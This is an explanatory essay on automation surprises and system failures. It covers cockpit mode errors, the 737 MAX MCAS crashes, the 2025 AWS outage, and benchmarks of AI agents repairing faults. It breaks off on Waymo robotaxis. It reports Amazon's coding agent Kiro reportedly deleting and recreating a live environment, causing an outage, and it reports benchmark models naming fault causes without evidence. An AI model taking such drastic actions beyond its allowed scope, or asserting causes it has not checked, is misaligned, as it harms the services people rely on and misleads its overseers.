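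### Modes and mode errors

A mode is a setting that determines what a machine does with a given input. On some ovens, the same knob sets the temperature in baking mode and the minutes in timer mode. A person makes a mode error when they do what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. If the oven is in timer mode, someone who turns the knob to 180 to bake a cake sets a three-hour timer, and the oven stays cold.

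An Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992, probably because of a mode error. Its autopilot could follow a chosen descent angle or vertical speed, and pilots set both with the same knob. The crew probably wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. In the vertical speed mode, the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute, which is several times as steep. The aircraft hit a mountain and 87 people died.

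Johnson and Pritchett recreated this situation in a simulator for *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (1995). Airline pilots flew approaches using the angle mode, and on one approach an experimenter triggered the vertical speed mode instead. Ten of the 12 pilots failed to detect the fast descent before the aircraft had strayed well off its path. These pilots had little reason to suspect the mode because they had chosen the right one themselves, but a pilot who makes a mode error usually also believes the mode is right.

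Automation can also change modes without a pilot selecting the new one, which researchers call an indirect mode change. Many of these changes are useful. For instance, when an aircraft climbs to its target altitude, the autopilot switches to holding that altitude. But pilots who do not anticipate the change will misunderstand what the aircraft does next.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how an indirect mode change contributed to the crash of another A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had a descent mode that set the engines to idle and ignored the altitude limits the pilots had programmed. A pilot could select this mode directly, but it also came on if he entered a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. The pilot at Bangalore did this, probably without realising how close he was to that target.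 The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

### What pilots missed in the simulator

To test how well pilots understood cockpit automation, Nadine Sarter and David Woods asked 20 airline pilots to fly an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours of experience with the aircraft's automation, and six were finishing their training on it.

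The pilots handled routine tasks well. For example, fewer than six had any difficulty changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. They did much worse when the researchers asked about unusual situations.

Just before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abandon it at 40 knots. On this aircraft, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, pushes the throttle levers to take-off power and keeps pushing until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. If a pilot pulls the levers back at 40 knots and then lets go without disconnecting the autothrottle, the levers move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the step of disconnecting it. The other four included it at once, but one of them thought it was standard procedure and didn't know the reason for it.

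Later, the pilots had to say how they would leave the automatic approach mode if air traffic control told them to turn away from another aircraft. Three pilots knew all three ways to do so, and seven knew none. Six thought they could press the approach button again, which would have done nothing.

The researchers also switched off the simulated radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, which made the beam's pointer and the guidance bars vanish from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at that display. Sarter and Woods conclude that making a symbol disappear is a poor way to signal a fault.

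Experience helped with some of this. Five of the six trainees, but only two of the 14 experienced pilots, at least once entered a new target, such as an altitude, and forgot to switch on a mode that would fly to it. But Sarter and Woods report no major difference between the groups on the abandoned take-off. Pilots rarely abandon a take-off, so they have little chance in ordinary flying to discover what they have misunderstood.

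These numbers don't show how often pilots get into trouble, because the researchers chose tasks they expected to be difficult. The pilots also described the abandoned take-off instead of performing it. Two said they would hold the levers back by hand, and others might have done the same once they felt the levers move. The study is better evidence of gaps in pilots' knowledge than of what they would do in an emergency.

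Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, went on to test pilots in a more realistic simulator of the A320, one of the most automated airliners of the time. Mode errors still occurred, and pilots also seemed to have more opportunities to intervene late or not at all when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggest that this may be because the A320's automation did more on its own and its parts affected one another more. Trouble with older equipment usually required a pilot to press something, but on an aircraft like the A320 it could also develop without any pilot input.

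### How an automation surprise develops

Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings (1997) also counted cases in which the automation fails to do something the crew expected as automation surprises. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) explains that such surprises happen when a mode error or an indirect mode change creates a gap between what the crew think the automation will do and what it will actually do. The crew usually notice the gap from the aircraft's odd behaviour, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from their displays. By then they may have little time to recover.

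According to Woods and Sarter, automation is most likely to surprise its users when it acts without an immediately preceding instruction, they don't fully understand how it works in different situations, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Authority, meaning how much the automation can do to the aircraft, affects the consequences of a surprise more than its likelihood, so a system that can only switch on a cabin light may surprise the crew often without hurting anyone.

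Woods and Sarter found many of these breakdowns in simulators. In normal flying they found occasional ones, which were mostly harmless, though a few contributed to accidents or near misses. They credit pilots' expertise for this, since pilots learn when to be careful and when to switch the automation off. That is plausible, but the surprises might also be harmless because most of them happen high above the ground, where pilots have time to respond.

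The problem led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to review cockpit design in the mid-1990s. Learmount, writing for the aviation news service FlightGlobal, reported that the review team expected more accidents if nobody acted soon. The team also recognised that economic pressure discourages safety changes that have no strong link to an accident.

### The software Boeing added to the 737 MAX

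Boeing first flew the 737 in 1967 and built it low to the ground. IEEE Spectrum's *How the Boeing 737 Max Disaster Looks to a Software Developer* lists the fan diameter as 100 centimetres on the original engine and 176 on the MAX's. The larger engines wouldn't fit under the wing, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. IEEE Spectrum reports that the nose then tended to rise when pilots applied power. The engine housings also produced extra lift when the nose was already high. This made the control column easier to pull as the aircraft approached a stall, although certification rules require it to become harder.

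Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) was too large, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. This adjustment is called trimming.

The early design of MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and activated only at high speed and when two kinds of sensor both indicated an unusual manoeuvre. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the second kind of sensor. *The Emergence of Accidental Autonomy* (Faulkner and Nicholson, 2020) uses MCAS as an example of a system that becomes autonomous through small changes under economic pressure, without anyone intending it.

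The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. If that sensor read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down even in level flight. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on their control columns, but it started again five seconds after they released the switches.

Pilots could therefore respond to every activation and still lose control of the aircraft. If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot trims it back by only 2, the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees out of position after five rounds, as far as one uncorrected activation would have moved it.

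### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali fitted a replacement angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. Indonesian investigators later found that the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. During that evening's flight to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, who had an off-duty colleague with them in the cockpit, used two cutout switches to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor. They then adjusted the stabiliser with a hand-turned wheel and landed safely. They did not mention their use of the cutout switches in the maintenance log, or the stall warning that had continued through the flight.

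The next morning a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft, operating as Lion Air flight 610. Almost at once the captain's control column began to shake, the warning for a stall. Other alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS became active, because it worked only with the flaps up.

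Neither pilot knew that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals and training. The captain trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times while the first officer searched a handbook for a procedure that fitted. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed for shorter periods, so the nose dropped further each time MCAS activated. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea about eleven minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

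The captain had been keeping the aircraft up by trimming, much as the autopilot of the Boeing 747 over the Pacific had kept its wings level after an engine failed. In both cases, the pilot who took over had to make corrections without having seen how large they needed to be.

An alert showing that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed might have helped the crew. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) reports that this alert did not work on 80% of MAX aircraft, and that Boeing had known this for years while the FAA learned of it only after the crash.

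### Ethiopian Airlines 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots that if a false sensor reading made the aircraft trim nose-down, they should follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which ends with using the cutout switches. In an analysis that December, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software was not corrected. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the correction.

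Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019. Its left angle-of-attack sensor failed seconds later, and the captain's column started shaking. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots trimmed only part of the way back, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Within about 40 seconds of the first MCAS activation, they had moved the cutout switches as the procedure required.

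This stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser pointing the nose down. The crew then had to move it with the hand wheel, but the engines were still at take-off power and the aircraft was going so fast that the air pressing on the tail kept the wheel from turning. After more than two minutes, they apparently switched the electric motor back on to raise the nose, but used it only briefly. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft hit the ground about six minutes after take-off. All 157 people on board died, bringing the toll of the two crashes to 346.

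Investigators disagreed about how much the crew's actions mattered. Ethiopian investigators blamed the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that these were a cause, but objected that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures, including reducing engine power. The objection is fair, but it is less useful for predicting what another crew would have done with the control column shaking and the nose dropping.

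### How Boeing expected pilots to respond

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It assumed pilots would soon recognise the problem, pull back on the column, use the trim to relieve the force and, if the stabiliser kept moving, use the cutout switches from memory. In a September 2019 report, the NTSB examined how Boeing had tested this assumption.

Boeing's test pilots had flown a simulator in which the stabiliser moved as it would after a false activation of MCAS. But the simulation did not include a sensor fault, so the pilots did not face the shaking column or the airspeed and altitude warnings that such a fault causes. The crews of both flights that crashed had been dealing with such warnings before MCAS moved the stabiliser.

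The movement also looked different from the runaway stabiliser that pilots had learned about in training, which kept moving. MCAS stopped when a pilot used the trim switches, then started again after a pause. Another system on the 737 regularly moves the trim wheel in normal flight, so a moving wheel alone was not a clear sign of trouble.

Boeing expected pilots to react within about four seconds. In 2020, a congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a 2012 simulator test and had judged the result catastrophic.

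Boeing tested the pilot and the software together, as Morey, Rayo and Woods recommend for hospitals, but it tested them on an unrealistically simple version of the failure. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider all the alerts a fault could set off and how pilots would respond to them.

### "Wrong, strong and silent"

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, and David Woods describe MCAS as wrong, strong, silent and difficult to direct. It was wrong because it responded to a steep climb that wasn't happening, doing what Boeing had programmed it to do when an aircraft's nose was too high. Dekker and Woods borrow the term "literal-minded machine" from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1950 about machines that cannot detect whether their model of the world matches reality.

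MCAS was "strong" because it had the authority to move the stabiliser a long way, repeatedly. Dekker and Woods use "silent" to mean that pilots couldn't see what the automation was doing or would do next. It was difficult to redirect because the crew had to switch off the electric trim and then needed it to recover the aircraft.

MCAS was "silent" only in the sense that nothing in the cockpit showed the pilots which system was turning the trim wheels, or why. The wheels, beside the pilots' knees, are large and noisy, and they turned every time MCAS acted. The cockpit was also full of warnings, and more noise would not have supplied the missing information.

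Dekker and Woods also argue that the automation included the sensor, the alerts and the means of stopping it, as well as the software. They therefore object to the claim that, because the software followed its design and only the sensor was faulty, the automation itself didn't fail. In their view, a designer who counts only the software will overestimate the automation's reliability. This is the most useful part of their argument for engineers, because it identifies parts of the system to include in a safety assessment.

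Dekker and Woods are less persuasive when they present the accidents as evidence of a general and growing risk. Comparing the two sensors, an ordinary engineering precaution, would probably have prevented both crashes. They anticipate this objection and answer that organisations always treat such accidents as isolated design mistakes. Earlier crashes partly support them. At Nagoya in 1994, an Airbus A300 autopilot trimmed the nose up while the pilots pushed it down, until the aircraft stalled. But a list of accidents doesn't show whether they are becoming more common. Dekker and Woods also say that better methods are worth their cost, but they don't estimate that cost.

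### Certification, commercial pressure and training

Other explanations put more weight on the regulator. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. An article from the University of York quotes Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, as saying that the FAA pretends to inspect and "Boeing pretends to be inspected". This is an exaggeration, since FAA staff did review the MAX. But Dekker and Woods report that in 2015 a Boeing employee with this delegated authority asked whether a single faulty sensor could make MCAS behave incorrectly, and that Boeing's test pilots dismissed the concern.

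Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required it. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Because of this deception, the FAA left MCAS out of the report that determined what airlines had to teach.

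These explanations concern how the software got into service, so they are compatible with Dekker and Woods's phrase "wrong, strong and silent", which describes what it did in service. Dekker and Woods also say that organisational and financial pressures overwhelmed the engineers.

The emphasis on crew training implies that better pilots would have saved both aircraft. The best evidence for this view is the Lion Air flight on the evening before the crash, whose crew stopped MCAS without knowing what it was. But of the three crews known to have faced this sensor failure in airline service, only that one landed, and it had a third pilot to help. The Ethiopian crew had received the instructions issued after the Lion Air crash, used the right switches, and still lost control. Better training would probably have improved the odds, but an aircraft that needs an unusually good or lucky crew after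 one sensor fails is poorly designed.

Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, describes two opposed ways of explaining such events. One compares an individual pilot's thinking with a norm, and the other examines how people and automation make sense of a situation together. The NTSB used both in its work on the MAX. In its 2019 report, it examined how the situation looked to the pilots, while in its comments on the Ethiopian report, it compared the crew's actions with the procedure.

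### Air France 447

On Air France flight 447, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, the automation stopped acting and the pilots had to take over, whereas MCAS kept acting when it should have stopped. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 35,000 feet at night when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected.

The computers also switched the flight controls to a mode without stall protection, because they lacked reliable airspeed readings. In the normal mode, an Airbus prevents its pilots from stalling it, however hard they pull on the control stick. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

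The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured airspeed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the sensor data as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. French investigators thought this might have confused the crew. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

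The airspeed readings had recovered within about a minute. When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was flying level at a safe speed, and the pilots could have kept it flying by leaving the nose and engine power roughly where they were. They took over a sound aircraft with an unexplained fault, and they had almost no practice flying by hand at that altitude. An audience member at a meeting covered by the Flight Safety Foundation attributed this lack of practice to airlines that require automation for nearly the whole flight.

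After such accidents, it is easy to blame the last person who touched the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a collision, because the operator absorbs the blame for the failure of a system they had limited control over. The comparison suits Flight 447 quite well, but the pilots did have control for the last four minutes, and they kept the aircraft stalled by holding the nose up.

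### Handing over an aircraft already in trouble

In other cases the automation first compensates for a problem until it reaches its limit, like the 747's autopilot and Bainbridge's reactor controller.

In February 2009, two automatic systems on a Turkish Airlines 737-800 approaching Amsterdam relied on different instruments to measure the aircraft's height above the ground. The left instrument wrongly showed that the aircraft was almost on the runway. The autothrottle used that instrument, so it cut the engines to idle as it would for a landing. The autopilot used the other instrument, which worked, and continued to follow the approach path.

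With the engines at idle, the aircraft could stay on that path only by raising its nose and losing speed, so the autopilot kept raising the nose. The flight path looked right, and the crew, who were late with their landing checks, did not notice the falling speed. The stall warning came about 460 feet above the ground. The first officer pushed the throttle levers forward, but nobody had disconnected the autothrottle, and it pulled them back to idle. The captain then applied full power, but too late to prevent the crash, which killed nine people.

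Sixteen years earlier, Sarter and Woods had found that most of the pilots they studied would forget to disconnect the autothrottle when abandoning a take-off. The thrust levers moved forward in one case and back in the other, but the gap in understanding is the same. The accident also involved a single faulty sensor that fed a powerful system on a Boeing 737, almost ten years before Lion Air 610.

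Bainbridge's idea of detecting unusual corrections would have suited this flight. A warning that the nose was unusually high for that stage of an approach could have alerted the crew while they still had enough altitude to recover.

### What changed after the crashes

Regulators worldwide grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree by more than a set amount. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, and it cannot move the stabiliser too far for pilots to counteract with the control column. Boeing also repaired the alert that shows when the sensors disagree.

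The redesigned software therefore shuts off when its sensors disagree, as the autopilot of Flight 447 did. This is safer for MCAS because the pilots don't have to take over a task. MCAS is normally inactive, and European regulators concluded that the MAX can fly safely without it.

Pilots moving from an older 737 could once qualify for the MAX with a short computer course, but they now need simulator training that covers MCAS and a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. In November 2022, the FAA published guidance for airline pilots in general on managing the flight path, which includes hand flying and supervising automation. The guidance is advisory, and airlines can meet the rules in other ways.

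In December 2020 Congress changed the certification law to require manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path or speed without a command from the crew, and about how that system can fail. The law also made the FAA review its assumptions about how pilots respond to faults, and gave it more control over the company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf. In August 2024 the FAA tightened its rules on hidden faults that could lead to disaster if one more failure occurred.

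The law also addressed confusing alerts by requiring any airliner certified after December 2022 to have a modern system that helps pilots decide which alert to deal with first. Boeing had not finished certifying the two remaining versions of the MAX by then, and redesigning their cockpits would have made them different from the MAX aircraft already in service. Congress exempted them and, in exchange, required Boeing to equip the whole MAX fleet with a further source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to turn off a false stall warning.

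## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

The Turkish Airlines crash near Amsterdam involved two automatic systems that worked from different information about the same aircraft. A cloud computing company runs many more automatic systems than an airliner does, and no single engineer fully knows how they depend on one another.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and software to other companies, which use them to run websites and apps. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault disrupted its US-EAST-1 region, a group of data centres in Northern Virginia, for about fourteen and a half hours. InfoQ (2025) describes this as AWS's most popular region and reports that the outage affected most services there. The details come mainly from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, which does not say how many customers were affected.

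### How an address disappeared

The outage began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use to store their own data. Programs reach DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into the numerical addresses of machines. DynamoDB's addresses belong to load balancers, which spread incoming requests over many servers. Services like DynamoDB keep hundreds of thousands of DNS records, far too many for people to update by hand as machines fail or AWS adds new ones.

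Two programs do this work. The DNS Planner checks the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan that lists the addresses each name should lead to. The DNS Enactor applies the plan. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor in separate parts of the region, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

Shortly before midnight Pacific time (3 a.m. in Virginia), one copy was running unusually slowly. When it started, it had correctly confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use. While it worked through its list, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and another copy quickly applied one of them. The slow copy then reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. By then the fast copy had finished and was deleting out-of-date plans, including the one the slow copy had just put into use. This left DynamoDB's main address with an empty record.

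Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which program acts first. Something similar could happen with a staff rota on a noticeboard. One employee checks before lunch that his rota is the latest, then pins it up after lunch in place of a newer one. A colleague clearing out old rotas throws it away, and the board is left empty.

The automation couldn't repair the record, because deleting the active plan had prevented every copy of the Enactor from applying another one. From 11:48 PM, every attempt to make a new connection through that address failed.

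AWS writes that it designed this automation for resilience, but in Woods's terms it was designed for robustness. Running three copies protects against the loss of one, which is a foreseeable problem, but the race condition could happen only because more than one copy was running.

### How the recovery overloaded the system

By 12:38 AM, engineers had traced the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records. By 1:15 they had temporary fixes that reconnected some internal services and repaired tools they needed for the rest of the work. They restored all the DNS information by 2:25, and customers could connect again within another 15 minutes.

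More than four-fifths of the disruption was still to come, and most of it involved EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Each virtual server runs on a physical machine. For each machine, a manager program holds a temporary record called a lease, which it has to renew every few minutes. Renewal requires DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since 11:48 PM. Virtual servers that were already running kept working normally, but AWS couldn't start new ones on a machine without a lease.

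When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts expired before it could complete them, and each failed attempt created more work. The manager was saturated even though the original fault was gone, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Its engineers tried several steps before limiting incoming requests at 4:14 AM and restarting some of the computers running the manager, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 AM, every machine had a lease again. Many customers still couldn't start new servers, now partly because the engineers were deliberately turning requests away.

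The delay had also created a backlog in the program that sends network settings to new virtual servers. From 6:21 AM, customers could start servers, but these had no working connection. Another automatic system tests whether servers behind a load balancer are healthy and removes those that fail. It tested new servers before their settings arrived, removed them, and brought them back when a later test succeeded. The constant changes overloaded the testing system and triggered an automatic switch that took more capacity out of service. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic switching and returned all the healthy machines to service.

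EC2 recovered fully at 1:50 PM. Before then, people phoning companies that use Amazon's call-centre service had heard busy tones or silence. For the first three hours, AWS customers couldn't open a support case online. AWS had moved its support site to another region, as planned, but a program there returned wrong information about accounts and locked out legitimate users. The designers had only prepared for that program failing to respond. Engineers finished repairing the last affected databases at 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the record went blank.

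### Three ways to fail

Woods and Branlat's *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* illustrates its three patterns with urban firefighting and crisis management. The outage is a clear case of one of them, decompensation, or running out of responses. The lease manager could handle the ordinary flow of renewals but not a whole region's worth at once. The people and software together did not decompensate, however, because the engineers could still reduce the demand on the lease manager.

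The outage also shows parts of a system working at cross-purposes. Deleting old plans is good practice, and removing a server that fails a health test is usually right. Removing servers was wrong that morning because the tests were failing for a reason unrelated to the servers' health, and the region was already short of capacity. Another program kept trying to replace database machines with new ones that EC2 couldn't start, and the databases were unusable while they waited.

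The pattern seen in firefighting crews also fits these programs, since designers gave each program its own goal, and Woods (2025) writes in seminar slides about miscoordination in networks of people and software agents. AWS's summary doesn't suggest that its engineering teams got in each other's way, but a company would be unlikely to publish that if they had.

The outage does not show the remaining pattern, getting stuck in an outdated approach. The slow Enactor's reliance on an outdated check was a timing error in one program, and counting it would stretch the pattern to cover almost any software fault involving old data. The engineers changed their approach when their early attempts failed. AWS may have trusted its DNS automation for too long because it had always worked, but there is no published evidence that anyone explained away warnings, as Woods says NASA did before the loss of Columbia.

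### How engineers find a fault they don't understand

AWS describes what its engineers did but says very little about how they worked out what to do. *Winter storm STELLA*, a report published after a 2017 workshop, is about that kind of thinking. It came from SNAFUcatchers, a consortium of Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University, and is named after a storm that stranded some participants in New York. At the workshop, about 20 people discussed three software failures that engineers had contained before they became full outages.

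Engineers can't see a program running. They infer what is happening from text and graphs on a screen, using a mental model of how the system works. Each person's model covers only part of the system and goes out of date as colleagues change things. The report opens with "Woods' theorem", the claim that as a system grows more complex, any one person's model of it rapidly becomes less accurate. The report calls this a theorem but offers neither a proof nor measurements.

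In one case, a team wanted to build a single test server and assumed this couldn't affect other machines. But an automatic update tool picked up the new instructions and began installing an incompatible version of the web server program on several hundred machines. The new version wouldn't start, so the site lost more working servers every ten minutes. It stayed up on a handful of machines that kept the old version because their automatic updates happened to be broken.

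The engineers in these cases succeeded without a complete model. They first looked widely for clues, then quickly formed and dropped explanations, correcting their models as they learned more. They mostly typed simple commands instead of using their sophisticated monitoring displays, which usually show the kinds of problems someone has anticipated. Calling in more experts helped, but someone had to stop working on the fault to brief them.

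All three cases also involved what SNAFUcatchers call a strange loop, in which a tool depends on the thing it is supposed to help fix. When the web servers failed, for example, so did the monitoring tools that ran on the same program. The AWS engineers likewise had to repair their internal tools before they could go further.

Three cases are a small sample, and the companies chose them from their successes. Engineers who failed to contain a fault may have searched in the same way. SNAFUcatchers also claim that without constant human effort, internet platforms would stop working, "many in days, most in weeks, all within a year", but they give no data for this. The AWS outage is at least a good example of this dependence on people, since the empty record would have stayed empty until a person intervened.

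### Blameless reviews and deliberate faults

If engineers depend on partial models, their company needs ways to correct them. One way is to hold a blameless review after an incident, where the people involved can explain what they saw and did without fear of punishment. Companies hold these reviews because frightened people withhold useful information. Participants in the workshop said they repeatedly discovered in reviews that their systems didn't work the way they had thought.

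SNAFUcatchers point out that most of these reviews are really "sanctionless". People may still say that an engineer's command caused the trouble, but nobody gets punished for it. Even this is hard to maintain after an expensive failure, when senior managers take an interest and participants may avoid awkward subjects. Reviews rarely cover staffing or production pressure, and few people read old ones.

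According to SNAFUcatchers, the accounts companies publish are "pale and stale" compared with what insiders know. AWS's summary is better than that, but it leaves out the steps its engineers tried unsuccessfully before 4:14 AM, which engineers elsewhere could have learned a lot from.

In fault injection, engineers cause a fault under controlled conditions, for example by switching off a server or delaying its messages, and watch how the system and its operators cope. This is meant to help people correct their understanding of the system before an accident forces them to. It also gives operators practice, like the simulator sessions that Bainbridge wanted for control rooms.

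Fault injection might not have found the race condition. Switching off one Enactor would only have shown that the others kept working. A tester would have had to slow one Enactor by the right amount while another was clearing out old plans, which is unlikely unless somebody already suspected the problem. The collapse of the lease manager would have been easier to discover. Cutting the manager off from DynamoDB for two hours, in a large enough test system, would probably have exposed it and given engineers a chance to write the missing procedure.

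AWS is building tests of that recovery. It also switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the race condition, and it is limiting how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The limit is a more general remedy than fixing the race condition, because it helps whatever the reason for the failed checks.

### Amazon's disputed AI incidents

The programs in the October outage followed fixed rules. Companies are now also giving this kind of work to AI agents, which choose their own sequence of actions. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that one of these agents had caused an outage at AWS. According to GeekWire, the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system in December. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted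 13 hours.

Amazon replied that the cause was a user's mistake in setting access permissions, not AI. It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. No customers had contacted the company about it. Amazon called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

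The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, but it blames the permissions that allowed this and adds that any tool or person with the same permissions could have caused the same problem. That is true, but an engineer with those permissions might have chosen a less drastic repair. Dekker and Woods would count both the permissions and the agent as part of the automation, so asking whether the user or the AI was at fault doesn't explain much. Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems, which helps only if reviewers have time to do it properly.

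A similar dispute followed in March, about outages of Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that, according to CNBC, the reference was removed before the meeting about the incidents. Another Fortune article (2026) describes a note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, admitted that safeguards for generative AI weren't fully established. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

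Amazon answered that only one of these incidents involved AI, and none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an out-of-date internal wiki. Amazon treats this as a user error too. It could equally be an example of the outdated mental models that SNAFUcatchers describe, though here the engineer's came from an AI tool. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, took Amazon's two replies as a sign that it had shifted from informing people to coping.

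These incidents are weak evidence about how dangerous AI agents are in general. Showing that agents make outages more common would require comparing how often changes go wrong with and without agents, and Amazon has not published those figures.

### How well AI agents repair faults

Researchers have started to measure whether agents can do the job that AWS's engineers did. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into working test systems and has an agent diagnose and repair them. Across 90 problems, different combinations of agent and model diagnosed between 38.1% and 72.6% of the faults and repaired between 40.4% and 78.5%. They did well on application faults but much worse on other kinds, such as those in hardware or the operating system. When two things were wrong at once, they tended to find only part of the problem.

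Some of the problems resemble the collapse of the lease manager. In one, the researchers put a hotel-booking application under heavy load and briefly strain its processor. Requests time out after 50 milliseconds, and the application retries each one up to 30 times, so the overload continues after the strain ends.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. A repair counts only if the service works under continuing traffic, the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the fault, and the agent has not damaged protected data or made unauthorized changes. The best agent passed 64.3% of the time on 20 tasks.

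An agent can also be right for poor reasons. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 754 recorded faults, and the best accuracy was 78%. But in about 30% of cases GPT-5, a model from 2025, named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it. Accuracy scores count a lucky guess as fully correct, but the engineers in the STELLA cases considered it much riskier to act when the cause was only speculation. Models that work only from written incident reports often invent plausible causes. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a model attributed a failure to upload files to a vague "backend" problem, when the real cause was a changed setting in the system that directs traffic. Automatic scoring still rated the answer highly because it shared many words with the correct one.

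Comparisons with people are rare. Fu and colleagues cite a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. That gap may not hold for the strongest agents now available.

These results count against Woods's view that adapting beyond the competence envelope is fundamentally human, because the agents repaired many faults without a script. But somebody had designed each fault and knew that a solution existed. The AWS engineers had no such assurance, and they had to decide which customers' requests to refuse while several services were failing together. The benchmarks also test AI alone, while companies are likely to use it alongside engineers. Joint activity testing, which Morey, Rayo and Woods propose for hospitals, would be a good way to test the two together.

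A company also has to decide how much an agent may do. To end the congestive collapse in October, an agent would have needed the authority to turn away customers across a whole region and restart the computers that manage its servers. With less authority, it could only have advised the engineers, but an agent with that much could cause another outage if its diagnosis were wrong. It would also have had to run somewhere that didn't depend on DynamoDB in Northern Virginia, or it would have failed too.

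## Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Two months after the AWS outage, another large automated system received more requests than it could handle, this time requests that people had to answer. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in San Francisco and other American cities. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, where some blocked buses, an ambulance and fire crews.

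### How the cars ask for help

A Waymo car steers and brakes itself, but it can request advice from a remote assistant when the right action is unclear. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), assistants don't watch the cars continuously, and a car can reject their advice.

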